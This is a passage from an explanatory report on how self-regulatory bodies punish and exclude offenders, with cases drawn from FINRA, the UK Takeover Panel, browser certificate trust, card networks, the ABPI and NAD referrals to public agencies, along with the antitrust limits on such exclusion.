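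Beyn's customers had not formally given him control of their accounts, but the SEC found that he controlled them in practice because he proposed nearly all the trades and customers routinely agreed. It also found that he had acted at least recklessly, which made the excessive trading churning, a form of fraud. The high costs made it virtually impossible for customers to profit, and Beyn had hidden those costs while earning $647,648 from the trades.

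A fine within the older range would have done little to deter him, because even the $110,000 maximum would have left him more than $537,000 ahead, and FINRA might never have caught him. To remove the profit, FINRA would have had to fine him well above the range or make him give up the money. It barred him instead, which ended his chance to earn more in the same way.

Taddonio's case was about supervision. Four brokers, including Beyn, traded in the 37 accounts that produced the most revenue for the firm. Those customers paid $5.9 million in charges and lost $9.2 million. From February 2013, Taddonio received monthly reports with the ratios already calculated. He cut the maximum commission and approved letters asking customers to confirm that they were happy with their account activity, but the letters did not tell them what they had paid. Brokers could make up for a lower commission by trading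 more often, and 10 of the 12 accounts with the deepest cuts still showed excessive trading.

Taddonio also lied when he testified on 20 March 2015 that nobody at the firm recorded telephone calls. Six days later, FINRA staff arrived unannounced, copied the firm's hard drives and found that someone had deleted hundreds of audio files from his computer. Receipts showed that the firm had bought 36 recording devices, and a photograph showed him in the same room as one of them. FINRA staff now contact firms before sending Rule 8210 requests in non-urgent cases, but this case suggests why they need to keep the option of arriving without notice.

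FINRA's Department of Enforcement filed the complaint in January 2016 (FINRA, 2017). The firm never answered it, and a hearing officer expelled the firm by default. After a hearing in which the three individual respondents represented themselves, the panel barred Beyn from the industry. It barred Taddonio from supervisory jobs for failing to supervise, and from all jobs in the industry for lying. When Taddonio appealed, the National Adjudicatory Council increased the penalty for failing to supervise to a complete bar. The SEC upheld the sanctions in April 2023, and a federal appeals court did the same in January 2025, nine years after the complaint.

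The bars began protecting customers before those nine years were over. They applied from the Council's decision in January 2019, because an appeal to the SEC does not suspend them. But that was still three years after the complaint and more than four years after the last trade in the table. A shorter procedure would have protected the public sooner, but it would have given two men whose careers were at stake less opportunity to contest the evidence.

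Both men argued that other brokers had received lighter sanctions. In *Beyn v. SEC* (2025), the Second Circuit gave this argument little weight because the other cases involved settlements or very different facts. The court's approach makes sense if brokers receive lighter penalties for settling, but it makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether FINRA treats similar conduct alike.

A June 2026 settlement had an outcome much like the Beyn case. FINRA expelled the New York brokerage Reid & Rudiger and barred its two founders for conduct that lasted from 2018 to 2023. FINRA (2026) reports annual turnover rates between 6.92 and 17.33 in 15 accounts, and Orrick (2026) puts the total cost to customers at about $2 million and their losses at about $2.7 million. The founders gave up their right to a hearing and still received the heaviest sanction, so settling does not always lead to a lighter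 penalty.

### What FINRA imposed in 2025

The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*. The 2025 figures come from its annual report, except for the number of actions, which is calculated from a 14.4% fall reported by Ascent RegTech.

| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines and surrendered profits | Restitution | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended |
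|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | $60.7 million | $25.2 million | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 782 | $97.9 million | $47.0 million | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 743 | $64.4 million | $26.2 million | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 610 | $103.2 million | $7.5 million | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 730 | $75.6 million | $24.0 million | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | About 625 | $77.6 million | $17.1 million | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 |

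The fines for 2025 are not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The 2024 total in FINRA's accounts is $66.0 million, not $75.6 million, so on that basis fines rose by $11.6 million in 2025. A single $26 million fine on the online broker Robinhood made up much of the 2025 total. ThinkAdvisor (2026) cites a narrower count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552. Both this count and the broader one fell by between a seventh and a quarter.

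FINRA rarely excludes people or firms. In 2025 it barred 187 people, about 3 in every 10,000 registered brokers, and expelled one firm, while 163 left. Most firms presumably leave for commercial reasons, but some collapse before FINRA can expel them. InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026) describes Reid & Rudiger, which had nine brokers, as "already dead in the water" when FINRA expelled it.

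It is harder to tell whether FINRA has become more lenient. Its workforce shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, and its chief executive has said that outcomes matter more than case numbers. Ascent RegTech sees the decline in actions as part of a shift towards deregulation. FINRA points out that the statistics omit cases it resolves informally, which it has been trying to do more often. Unless FINRA publishes how often warned firms offend again, outsiders cannot judge whether its informal warnings work.

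Small firms account for a growing share of cases. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) cites a lawyers' analysis that found actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020, while those against large firms had fallen by about 32%. Executives of small firms say that FINRA targets them because they cannot afford to fight. Nearly nine in ten members are small, so most cases would involve them even under neutral enforcement, but this does not explain the rise, because the number of small firms has been falling. Owners of small firms may also have more opportunity to cheat, since they often supervise themselves.

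### Fines or exclusion

A fine is most useful against a firm that can pay it and whose expulsion would disrupt its customers. In November 2026 FINRA fined a major brokerage $4.2 million for weak controls against money laundering and identity theft, among other failures. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports that the firm approved more than 120,000 accounts without properly verifying who the customers were. More than 50 of those customers had submitted a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document. The firm agreed to repair its controls and hire an independent consultant. Expelling it would have disrupted very many innocent customers.

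A large firm may treat fines as a cost of doing business. FINRA's total fines in 2025 were small by the industry's standards, and it returned $150 million in fees to its members that year, almost twice what it imposed in fines. For a large firm, an order to change its systems or a limit on new business may be a stronger sanction than the accompanying fine.

A bar suits people whom customers cannot safely deal with. It removes them whether or not they can pay a fine, but it does not compensate the customers they have already harmed. Only restitution does, and only if the money can be found. In 2025 FINRA ordered $17.1 million in restitution across an industry with 630,000 brokers. By comparison, customers had lost $9.2 million in the 37 accounts that were most lucrative for one firm, Craig Scott Capital.

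An SRO that keeps the fines it imposes has a reason to impose too many. FINRA keeps its fines, but its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* describes several safeguards. The operating budget assumes no fines, staff pay does not depend on them, and the board can spend the money only on listed purposes such as technology, training and investor education. In 2025 FINRA had $84.9 million of eligible spending and $74.2 million in fines to cover it, after excluding $3.4 million in surrendered profits. The safeguards reduce the incentive but do not quite remove it, because larger fines would have reduced the remaining $10.7 million that FINRA had to cover from its own reserves and surplus.

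Fines also work only if they are collected. The General Accounting Office found a collection rate of two-thirds for the 1990s. FINRA's recent accounts don't provide a newer rate, because their $2.7 million provision for credit losses in 2025 covers every kind of debt owed to FINRA. Collection remains difficult because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. It can suspend or expel a member who does not pay, but this is no threat to someone who has already left the industry or been barred by FINRA.

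FINRA's power to collect fines therefore depends on how much the person wants to remain a broker, and people in the worst cases often want this least. Legislatures can partly fix this problem. Most Canadian provinces let the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization, the country's SRO for investment dealers, file its penalty decisions with a court and enforce them like a judgment, although even a court cannot collect from someone who has already spent the money.

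## Binding and punishing members without a statute

FINRA's bars work because federal law requires most brokers to join. An SRO without such a law relies on others to make its penalties effective. Other firms may refuse to deal with the offender, a bank may deduct a charge from the offender's receipts, or partners may stop working with a firm that the SRO has publicly condemned.

### Cold-shouldering in UK takeovers

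In the 1950s some British company directors blocked takeover bids without consulting their shareholders. The Governor of the Bank of England introduced a first set of rules in 1959, and from 1968 the Takeover Panel administered a fuller code that had no statutory backing.

The official notes on *Section 952* of the Companies Act 2006 describe the sanctions the Panel had when Parliament gave it statutory powers. The Panel could censure an offender privately or publicly. For flagrant breaches, it could publish a statement that the offender was unlikely to comply with the code. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, and some professional bodies had rules that barred their members, in certain circumstances, from acting for anyone named in such a statement, a sanction known as cold-shouldering. A bidder usually needs a bank, a broker and lawyers, so their refusal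 can keep an offender out of takeovers.

The Panel had no statute of its own, so much of its power depended on a regulator that had one. An investment bank that acted for someone the Panel had cold-shouldered risked trouble with that regulator. An SRO that copied the Panel without such a regulator would have to rely on advisers to turn down fees voluntarily.

Cold-shouldering places little burden on advisers in practice because the Panel seldom uses it. National Law Review describes the case of Morton and Garner, two men who had not dealt openly with the Panel, as only the third of its kind in the Panel's history. One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers, counts the orders against them as the fifth and sixth. So few cases may mean that the threat works, that advisers stop most breaches before the Panel has to act, or that the Panel is reluctant to use its heaviest sanction.

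David King's case, which came after the Panel gained its statutory powers, shows why cold-shouldering alone may not protect shareholders. King acquired more than 30% of the voting rights in Rangers, the Glasgow football club. Anyone who crosses that threshold must offer to buy the other shareholders' shares. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cold shoulder ruling for breaches of the Takeover Code* (2019) reports that King made no offer, failed to consult the Panel and misled it. The Panel used its new powers to ask a Scottish court to order the offer, which King eventually made in 2019. That October the Panel cold-shouldered him for four years. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the present regulator, confirmed that no firm it regulates could act for him during that period on a transaction under the code. Without the court order, the Panel could still have cold-shouldered King, but the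 other shareholders might never have received their offer.

The Panel can now also order compensation for breaches of certain rules, although the law firm BCLP reports that practitioners still regard cold-shouldering as its most serious sanction. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, the Panel moved to a statutory footing because the UK had to comply with a European directive on takeovers, so the move is not evidence that the older system had failed. At first the statutory rules applied only to bids that the directive covered. According to the Takeover Panel's *RS 2005/5* (2006), this excluded companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms.

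An offender cannot escape by resigning, because the code applies to transactions, not members. But the sanction also covers only those transactions, so an investor who can avoid UK takeovers for a few years loses little. The Panel still uses it. In July 2024 it announced that it was cold-shouldering ten people over the property company MWB Group Holdings, the largest number so far according to Travers Smith's *Changes to the scope of the Takeover Code*.

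### Browsers and certificate authorities

When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks a digital certificate confirming who controls the address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. If a browser maker removes an authority from its list, visitors to sites with that authority's certificates see a warning instead of the page. Site owners then buy certificates elsewhere. Authorities and browser makers agree minimum rules in a joint forum, but the forum does not punish anyone, and each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust.

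Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities when Google decided in 2017 that Chrome would stop trusting its certificates. Google had found that Symantec failed to supervise partner companies that issued certificates in its name. Google put the number of suspect certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec acknowledged 127. After months of negotiation, Google set a two-stage schedule, under which Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a minority stake in the buyer.

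Entrust, another long-established authority, lost Google's trust in June 2024. In a statement quoted in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust had offered new commitments, but Google's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* found them too similar to earlier ones that Entrust had not kept. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive told customers the events behind the decision had no security implications. Both accounts may be accurate, because Google was punishing Entrust for repeatedly breaking rules and not fixing the causes, and did not need to show that an attacker had exploited the failures.

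Chrome would reject Entrust certificates dated after 11 November 2024 but accept older ones until they expired. Google (2024) noted that site owners could delay the effect by renewing with Entrust before the deadline. Administrators could also simulate the change in advance. Apple and Mozilla followed with deadlines later in November, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another competitor in 2025.

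Removing an authority is risky for a browser maker because the warnings appear on the websites of innocent customers. Users who cannot reach a bank or a shop may blame the browser and switch to another. The Symantec plan forced site owners to replace certificates that still worked. The later method avoided most of that disruption, which makes it easier for a browser maker to carry out a threat to remove an authority.

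A certificate authority whose certificates the major browsers no longer accept can still resell a competitor's certificates or serve private networks, but it cannot sell its own to ordinary websites. Such a strong penalty calls for an impartial judge, and this system has none. Google runs its own certificate authority, and Entrust had no independent tribunal to hear an appeal. DigiCert, which was inviting Entrust's customers to switch, also stood to gain from the penalty.

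### Charges passed down through the banks

Visa and Mastercard require shops that take their cards to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. A shop usually has a contract with the bank that processes its card payments, not with the card network, and the bank has a contract with the network. If criminals steal card data from a shop that broke the standard, the network charges the bank, which then recovers the money under its contract with the shop.

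Genesco, an American shoe and hat retailer, went through this process after hackers broke into its network. From late 2009 to late 2010, the hackers captured card details as Genesco sent them to its banks for approval. Visa concluded that Genesco had broken the security standard and charged the retailer's two banks about $13.3 million, mostly to cover fraud losses and the costs of other banks. The banks passed the charges on to Genesco. In 2013 Genesco sued Visa, arguing that it had not broken the standard and that the charges were unlawful penalties. The parties settled before trial.

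This chain of contracts solves the collection problem that FINRA still has. A shop's card receipts pass through the bank before they reach the shop, so the bank can often deduct what it is owed. Because the bank must pay the network whether or not the shop pays, it has a strong reason to make that deduction, and also a reason to check the shop's security beforehand. But if the shop goes bankrupt, the bank may bear the loss for a violation it did not commit.

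A shop can leave by refusing cards, but few can afford to. Changing banks does not help much, since every bank in the network has agreed to the same rules. When a bank drops a merchant for serious reasons, it also reports the merchant to a shared list that other banks check before accepting a new customer.

Under this arrangement, the firm that finally pays has little say. Visa dealt with the banks, and Genesco had to rely partly on the banks' legal rights to bring its case. A bank that can pass on the whole charge has little reason to contest it. An SRO that collects penalties through an intermediary should therefore let the accused firm appeal directly.

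### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) is a trade association with a code on how companies market prescription medicines. Its complaints arm, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), operates independently of the association. Members must follow the code, and more than sixty non-members have agreed to do so, according to the ABPI (2024). The PMCPA can demand a written promise to stop a breach, order an audit or a corrective statement, and reprimand a company publicly. It charges companies for handling their cases but does not fine them. The ABPI's board can suspend or expel a member.

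In June 2021 an anonymous health professional complained about a free weight-management course that a training company had advertised on LinkedIn. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, was paying for it. PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21* reports that Novo Nordisk had agreed to fund up to 13,000 places at £13.70 each, or about £178,000. It also covered the cost of a document, normally £79, that allowed pharmacists and others to supply Saxenda without an individual prescription. By July 2021, 4,399 people had finished the course and 599 had activated the document.

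Novo Nordisk denied every allegation, said it had supported the training at arm's length, and called the complaint malicious and defamatory. The PMCPA's panel ruled against it. On appeal in September 2022, the company accepted that it could not have approved the training under the code if it had created the material itself. The appeal board concluded that the course was disguised promotion and that the document was an inducement to prescribe. It reprimanded Novo Nordisk and reported it to the ABPI board.

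The ABPI board then had to judge Novo Nordisk, whose UK head, Pinder Sahota, was the association's president. Pink Sheet's *ABPI President Steps Down Amid Novo Nordisk Code Of Practice Breach* reports that he resigned during the case. At a meeting in October 2022, most board members present wanted to suspend the company immediately, but they fell short of the 75% majority that the association's articles require, so the board ordered an audit instead. The audit did not reassure them, and in March 2023, almost 21 months after the complaint, they voted unanimously to suspend the company for two years.

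The company lost its place in every ABPI group, including the board, and its access to the association's briefings. It had to accept two more audits, submit its materials for checking and report on its progress every quarter. The ABPI had imposed such a serious sanction only seven times in the previous 40 years.

Other organisations then added penalties that the ABPI had not ordered. The Royal College of Physicians said it had ended its partnership with Novo Nordisk and would return outstanding grants, because its sponsorship policy requires companies to comply fully with the code. The Royal College of General Practitioners announced that it had cancelled projects the company was funding (RCGP, 2023). An SRO can make suspension a heavier penalty if it persuades customers, funders or partners to require compliance in their own policies before a case arises.

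Novo Nordisk lost influence and some standing among doctors because of the suspension, but it kept its right to sell medicines. In September 2023, six months into the suspension, it launched the weight-loss drug Wegovy in Britain, both privately and through specialist National Health Service services (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2023).

It is harder to say whether the suspension changed the company's behaviour. In April 2024 the ABPI board still doubted that Novo Nordisk's global management was taking the case seriously. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group* counts four rulings in 2024 that the company had brought discredit on the industry. One concerned its failure to disclose almost £8 million in payments to the healthcare sector. But Novo Nordisk had found those payments in a review of its compliance systems and reported them itself, so the ruling may partly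 reflect better checking. The board readmitted the company in March 2025. The audits are confidential, so outsiders largely have to trust the board's judgement that the company had reformed.

The offender bore much of the cost of enforcement, since it has to pay for pre-vetting and can be charged for audits. The board members gave up time and faced the awkwardness of punishing a company whose executive had recently led them. Peer pressure can also work in private, as it does when INPO rates nuclear plants.

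### When the offender leaves first

A company can avoid a membership sanction by giving up its membership or withdrawing its agreement to follow the code. Theramex, a maker of women's medicines, did this in January 2026. The PMCPA's panel had found 13 breaches, including a failure over several years to keep prescribing information up to date. Theramex admitted to deeper problems in its internal processes. The appeal board asked a senior representative to return with evidence of improvement, but the company withdrew before that meeting.

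PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Theramex HQ UK Ltd* (2026) shows how little the appeal board could do once the company had left the self-regulatory scheme. The board reprimanded Theramex and ruled that it must undergo an audit if it ever wants to return. Responsibility for overseeing the company passed to the public regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The board complained that the exit had delayed oversight. Theramex told Fierce Pharma (*Theramex exits self-regulatory body after ‘systemic’ compliance failures*) that it had resolved the problems by April 2025 and thought it more appropriate for the MHRA to regulate it.

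Sandoz also left, in 2023, after the PMCPA ruled that it had promoted a medicine before approval, and Evolus left in 2025. Galderma, a non-member that had agreed to follow the code, earlier refused an audit and withdrew its agreement, according to Adams. These companies moved from a private regulator to a public one, the MHRA, which they presumably expected to be less troublesome, at least in the case at hand. Exit is a weaker threat to an SRO if the backstop regulator is stricter than the SRO.

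An SRO can also use its membership contract to make leaving less attractive. It might require several months' notice, keep jurisdiction over conduct during membership, and hold a deposit from which it can collect penalties. FINRA's two-year jurisdiction over former brokers has a similar purpose.

### When exclusion breaks antitrust law

Competitors who agree to shut someone out of a market may be running a boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court explained when an SRO may shut someone out. Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, was not a member of the Exchange, but his firms depended on private telephone lines to dealers who were members. Bonds and unlisted shares had no central trading floor, so he needed the lines to get the latest prices at once. The Exchange's rules required members to get its approval for such lines, and it gave temporary approval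 in the summer of 1958.

In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. It had not warned Silver. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials told him the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. His firms said they lost much of their business, and one soon stopped operating. He sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which allows victims to claim three times their losses.

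The Court reasoned that without any securities law, the disconnection would plainly have been an illegal group boycott, even though members had promised to follow the Exchange's orders when they joined, long before the dispute. But Congress had told exchanges to regulate themselves, and self-regulation often restrains trade. The Court therefore accepted that the Securities Exchange Act could justify a restraint, but only as far as the Act's purposes required. Refusing to give Silver reasons or a hearing served none of those purposes, so the Exchange lost. The Court did not need to decide whether the Exchange's reasons for cutting him off were good.

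At the time, the SEC could not review individual decisions of this kind. The Court said the case might have been different if the SEC had had that power. The 1975 reforms gave the SEC a larger role, and today's securities SROs have more protection from antitrust suits than the Exchange had in 1963.

An SRO without a statute would be in a weaker position than the Exchange in *Silver*, which could at least cite a federal law in its defence. But the Court later narrowed the automatic ban in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), which concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that an expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. In other cases, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. This helps a small club whose members can easily do without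 it, but is much less help to an SRO whose members would be seriously harmed by exclusion, because access is then likely to be something competitors need.

Official status does not necessarily protect a self-regulatory body from antitrust law either. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the board was a state agency, but practising dentists held six of its eight seats. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors who whitened teeth without a dental licence, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others to stop, and the competitors left the market. The board argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it acted for the state. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance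 of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not participate in the market itself.

US antitrust law treats separate decisions more leniently than joint ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so Google runs less legal risk when it alone decides which certificate authorities Chrome will trust than browser makers would if they voted together to exclude one. A company with monopoly power can still violate Section 2 by acting alone. The same distinction between separate and joint decisions applies to AI developers if they want to enforce safety rules against one another.

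### Safeguards

Fair procedure makes it harder for members to use an SRO against a competitor and leaves a record that a court can check. The table shows the main safeguards and how the British bodies apply them.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Members inventing a reason to exclude a competitor | The Takeover Code states the 30% threshold that King crossed |
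| Notice and reasons | An accused firm that cannot answer the charge | A drug company receives the report on its conduct before the ABPI board considers it |
| A hearing | A decision based on one side's information | The company may send representatives to put its case to the board |
| An appeal | An error or bias in the first decision | The MWB case went to the Takeover Panel's Hearings Committee and then to the Takeover Appeal Board |
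| Withdrawal of interested members | Competitors voting on a penalty from which they gain | ABPI board members involved in a case must withdraw, and the company may object to others |

The ABPI has also limited its board's discretion. In the Novo Nordisk case, the board chose the penalty itself. Under the 2024 procedure, the ABPI board must approve the appeal board's recommendation to suspend or expel a company unless the appeal board made an error or the penalty is manifestly disproportionate. This makes it harder for competitors on the board to act vindictively or protect a friend.

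These safeguards reduce the legal risk but do not remove it, because a fair hearing does not make a rule lawful if its real purpose is to fix prices or keep out cheaper competitors. The safeguards also take time, which matters when a violation is dangerous. While an appeal continues, the PMCPA can require a company to suspend material that may endanger patients, and the Court in *Silver* expected that an exchange could hold a hearing quickly enough to protect investors. An SRO that deals with urgent risks can therefore impose a temporary restriction first, if it gives its reasons at once and hears the firm soon afterwards.

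## Referring cases to public authorities

An SRO can publish a ruling, fine a member or shut a firm out of a market. It has to refer a case to a public authority when the case requires imprisoning someone, freezing a bank account or forcing an outsider to testify, because it has no power to do these things itself.

### Why an SRO gives a case away

The offender is often not a member. People who trade on inside information, for example, are usually investors or company insiders. Bryan Smith, who heads complex investigations at FINRA, told a House subcommittee that FINRA has no general authority over companies that issue shares, investment advisers, banks or most crypto businesses (Smith, 2026, *Statement of Bryan Smith*). His staff can find evidence against such offenders in brokers' records but cannot punish them.

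Sometimes the offender is a member, but the SRO's penalty is too light. Barring a broker from the industry ends their career, but a broker who stole from customers may also deserve prison, which only a prosecutor can seek. An SRO that handled the theft privately would shield the broker from criminal law. A member may also defy a ruling, which leaves a voluntary SRO with few options other than referral.

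What an agency needs from an SRO depends on the reason for the referral. FINRA mostly refers suspected crimes by outsiders, for which the agency needs evidence of what happened. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews US national advertising, refers members that defy its rulings, so the agency needs the ruling and proof that the member ignored it.

| Step | FINRA | NAD |
|---|---|---|
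| Trigger | Trading data, a complaint or a tip points to misconduct that FINRA cannot deal with alone | An advertiser refuses to take part, to say it will comply, or to carry out a ruling |
| Evidence needed | Signs of misconduct; FINRA need not have proved a violation | The refusal itself; NAD need not have ruled on the advertisement |
| Contents of the file | Typically trading records, traders' identities and a timeline | A review of the facts with exhibits, or the case file |
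| Who decides | FINRA staff | NAD staff or, after an appeal, the chair of the appeal board |
| What the agency must do | Nothing; it chooses its own cases | Nothing, though the FTC often replies by letter |
| What the public learns | Yearly totals | The advertiser's name and the reason for the referral |

### From a trading pattern to a prosecution

A typical insider trading inquiry starts when FINRA's systems flag unusual purchases shortly before a company announces a merger. FINRA asks brokers which customers placed the orders. It also asks the company for a timeline of the deal and a list of everyone who knew about it, and it asks whether those people recognise any of the traders' names. If FINRA learns that a banker on the deal once shared a flat with one of the buyers, it can refer the case to the SEC, which can subpoena the telephone and bank records that FINRA cannot get.

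Smith described a 2025 fraud that shows how FINRA and public authorities can divide the work. People in China posed on social media as American investment advisers, persuaded victims to buy a particular stock, and sold their own shares once the price rose. A brokerage noticed suspicious proceeds and told FINRA, which referred the case to the FBI and the Department of Justice. Investigators seized more than $200 million, and prosecutors charged seven people. FINRA then searched its own complaint files, found over 200 victims and told them how they might recover money. A similar referral a few months later led to the seizure of another $70 million.

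Smith was defending FINRA's usefulness before Congress, so he chose successful examples. He said it was "not unusual" for referrals to lead to prosecutions and financial penalties, but did not say how often this happened.

FINRA reported more than 700 fraud and insider trading referrals in 2014. Its later statistics count "market abuse referrals", which ranged from 1,369 to 1,935 a year between 2020 and 2024. Even in 2024, the lowest of those five years, FINRA made nearly two referrals for every new disciplinary action it filed. In 2025 it referred 1,729 cases of potential fraud, insider trading or other misconduct, according to its annual report. That is about a quarter more than in 2024, but the labels differ, so the increase may partly reflect a broader category.

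Many of these cases go to the states. NASAA, the state securities regulators' association, counted 510 referrals from FINRA in its 2025 data, more than three times as many as from the SEC. The SEC itself received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025, Orrick reports. Even if FINRA had sent it all of these cases, they would have made up only about 3% of that total. The SEC (2026) also closed 1,095 matters that year after investigating possible violations. FINRA's figures don't cover what happens after a referral, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its cases were among those closed.

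### What happens to advertisers who defy NAD

NAD belongs to BBB National Programs, a non-profit organisation that runs several self-regulatory schemes. Most NAD cases start when a company challenges a competitor's advertising, and NAD opens about a fifth itself. It can recommend, but not order, that an advertiser change or drop a claim.

Under the rules in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), an advertiser that loses a case before NAD has five business days to state whether it will comply or appeal. If it does neither, NAD may refer the matter to a government agency. An appeal costs the advertiser at least $27,000, while ignoring the ruling costs it nothing until an agency acts on the referral. If agencies are unlikely to act, advertisers have a reason to ignore the ruling rather than comply or appeal.

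An advertiser may also promise to comply and then fail to. NAD can ask it to report on its progress, usually within ten business days, and must refer it if it does not answer or has made no genuine attempt to change. ASO, a bandage maker, agreed to drop the claim "2x faster healing" after Johnson & Johnson challenged it. LegalReader's *NAD Refers ASO to FTC for Non-Compliance on “2x Faster Healing” Claim* (2025) reports that NAD referred the company to the FTC that April for failing to comply.

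The rules are less clear about advertisers who never reply. One clause requires NAD to send the facts to an agency when an advertiser chooses not to participate. Another says that NAD "may" refer an advertiser who misses the deadline to respond. Both clauses seem to cover an advertiser who never replies. A new SRO should avoid such an overlap, because a referred member could claim that staff had singled it out.

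BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists outcomes for the 143 cases NAD closed in 2025, and 12 of them, or about 8%, were referrals. Four of the 12 are also coded as compliance cases. NAD has in the past put compliance with its decisions above 90%. The referral rate is roughly consistent with that figure but does not measure compliance, because the 143 cases include some that NAD closed without a ruling, and NAD cannot recheck every advertisement that a company has promised to change. A sister scheme for direct selling companies had a 91% participation rate and made five referrals, according to BBB National Programs' *Direct Selling Self-Regulatory Council 2025 Activity Report* (2026).

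Most referrals go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and few have led to a lawsuit or an order. Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission’s Handling of Referrals* gives an FTC official's breakdown for an earlier period of five and a half years. Law enforcement action followed 2% of referrals. In another 8%, the FTC opened a formal investigation and later closed it. In 22%, it took no action or the outcome was unclear.

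But in 42% of cases the FTC either sent the company back to NAD or resolved the matter without an investigation. A telephone call was often enough to resolve it. The Coldest Water, which sells drinks bottles, had ignored NAD's questions about videos by social media influencers. It began cooperating within about a month of the referral, after the FTC contacted it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC?*. The review website Smile Prep rejected a ruling by NAD's appeal board but complied once FTC staff had explained the potential consequences, according to Kelley Drye's *Company Complies with NARB Decision on Review Disclosures After FTC Intervenes*.

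Other advertisers have successfully defied the threat of referral. Hisamitsu refused to give NAD evidence for its Salonpas pain patches, and the FTC then declined to act against it. The FTC took a year and a half to close its case on Implus, which sells shoe insoles, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Referral to FTC Ends with Discontinuance of Claims*. Implus eventually dropped its claims, but a misleading campaign can make its money in much less time.

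Manatt's *Numbers Don't Lie* cites figures for 2017 and 2018 that look better. In an analysis of 19 referrals, the FTC acted on 15, counting four that it sent back to NAD. The advertisers' association ANA (2019) counted 31 referrals in those two years, so the analysis may have covered only the cases with a known outcome.

### When the backstop weakens

A phone call from the FTC works only if the advertiser believes that something worse could follow. In 2026 the advertising lawyer Jennifer Adams described a "noted lack of action on NAD referrals" at the FTC and said that companies now consider it when deciding whether to participate. The FTC may also be less predictable than before. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (July 29, 2026)* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can remove FTC commissioners. The agency's priorities can therefore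 change quickly with the White House's.

NAD has responded by looking for other ways to back up its decisions. Adams was commenting on the case of Iron Rock Ventures, whose supplement label displayed "8,457MG" although each capsule contained 150 mg of the substance the product was named for. NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (2026) reports that the company never confirmed it would comply. NAD announced that it was referring the case to regulators, including state attorneys general, and to the platforms that had carried the advertising. It has referral arrangements with a group of attorneys general and with platforms such as Meta, according to Olshan's *State Attorneys General, NAD and Social Media Platforms*.

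Platforms can act faster than the FTC because they can remove an advertisement without going to court. Mondaq's *Even When NAD Doesn't Decide, It Decides* points out that NAD can refer a case to agencies and platforms without having ruled on the claim. An agency would have to establish that the advertisement broke the law before penalising anyone, but a platform might take it down even though nobody has found it misleading.

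Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) relies less on referral. It rules on an advertisement whether or not the advertiser takes part, and it publishes the ruling. If the advertiser persists, the ASA can ask publishers and platforms to refuse the advertiser's advertisements, and can buy search advertisements that warn the public about the advertiser. It normally refers the advertiser to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service, only after trying these measures. Television and radio stations must follow ASA rulings as a condition of their licences, and the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, can fine them if they do not.

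The ASA's backstop has also become stronger. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law without first going to court. NAD moved a little towards the British approach in the Iron Rock case, where it ruled on the merits even though the company does not seem to have taken any real part.

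### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

An agency can act on a referral only if the conduct broke a law, and defying a voluntary SRO is usually legal. Under NAD's rules, its decisions are not findings that anyone has broken the law. But a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it may have committed an offence, regardless of the SRO's authority.

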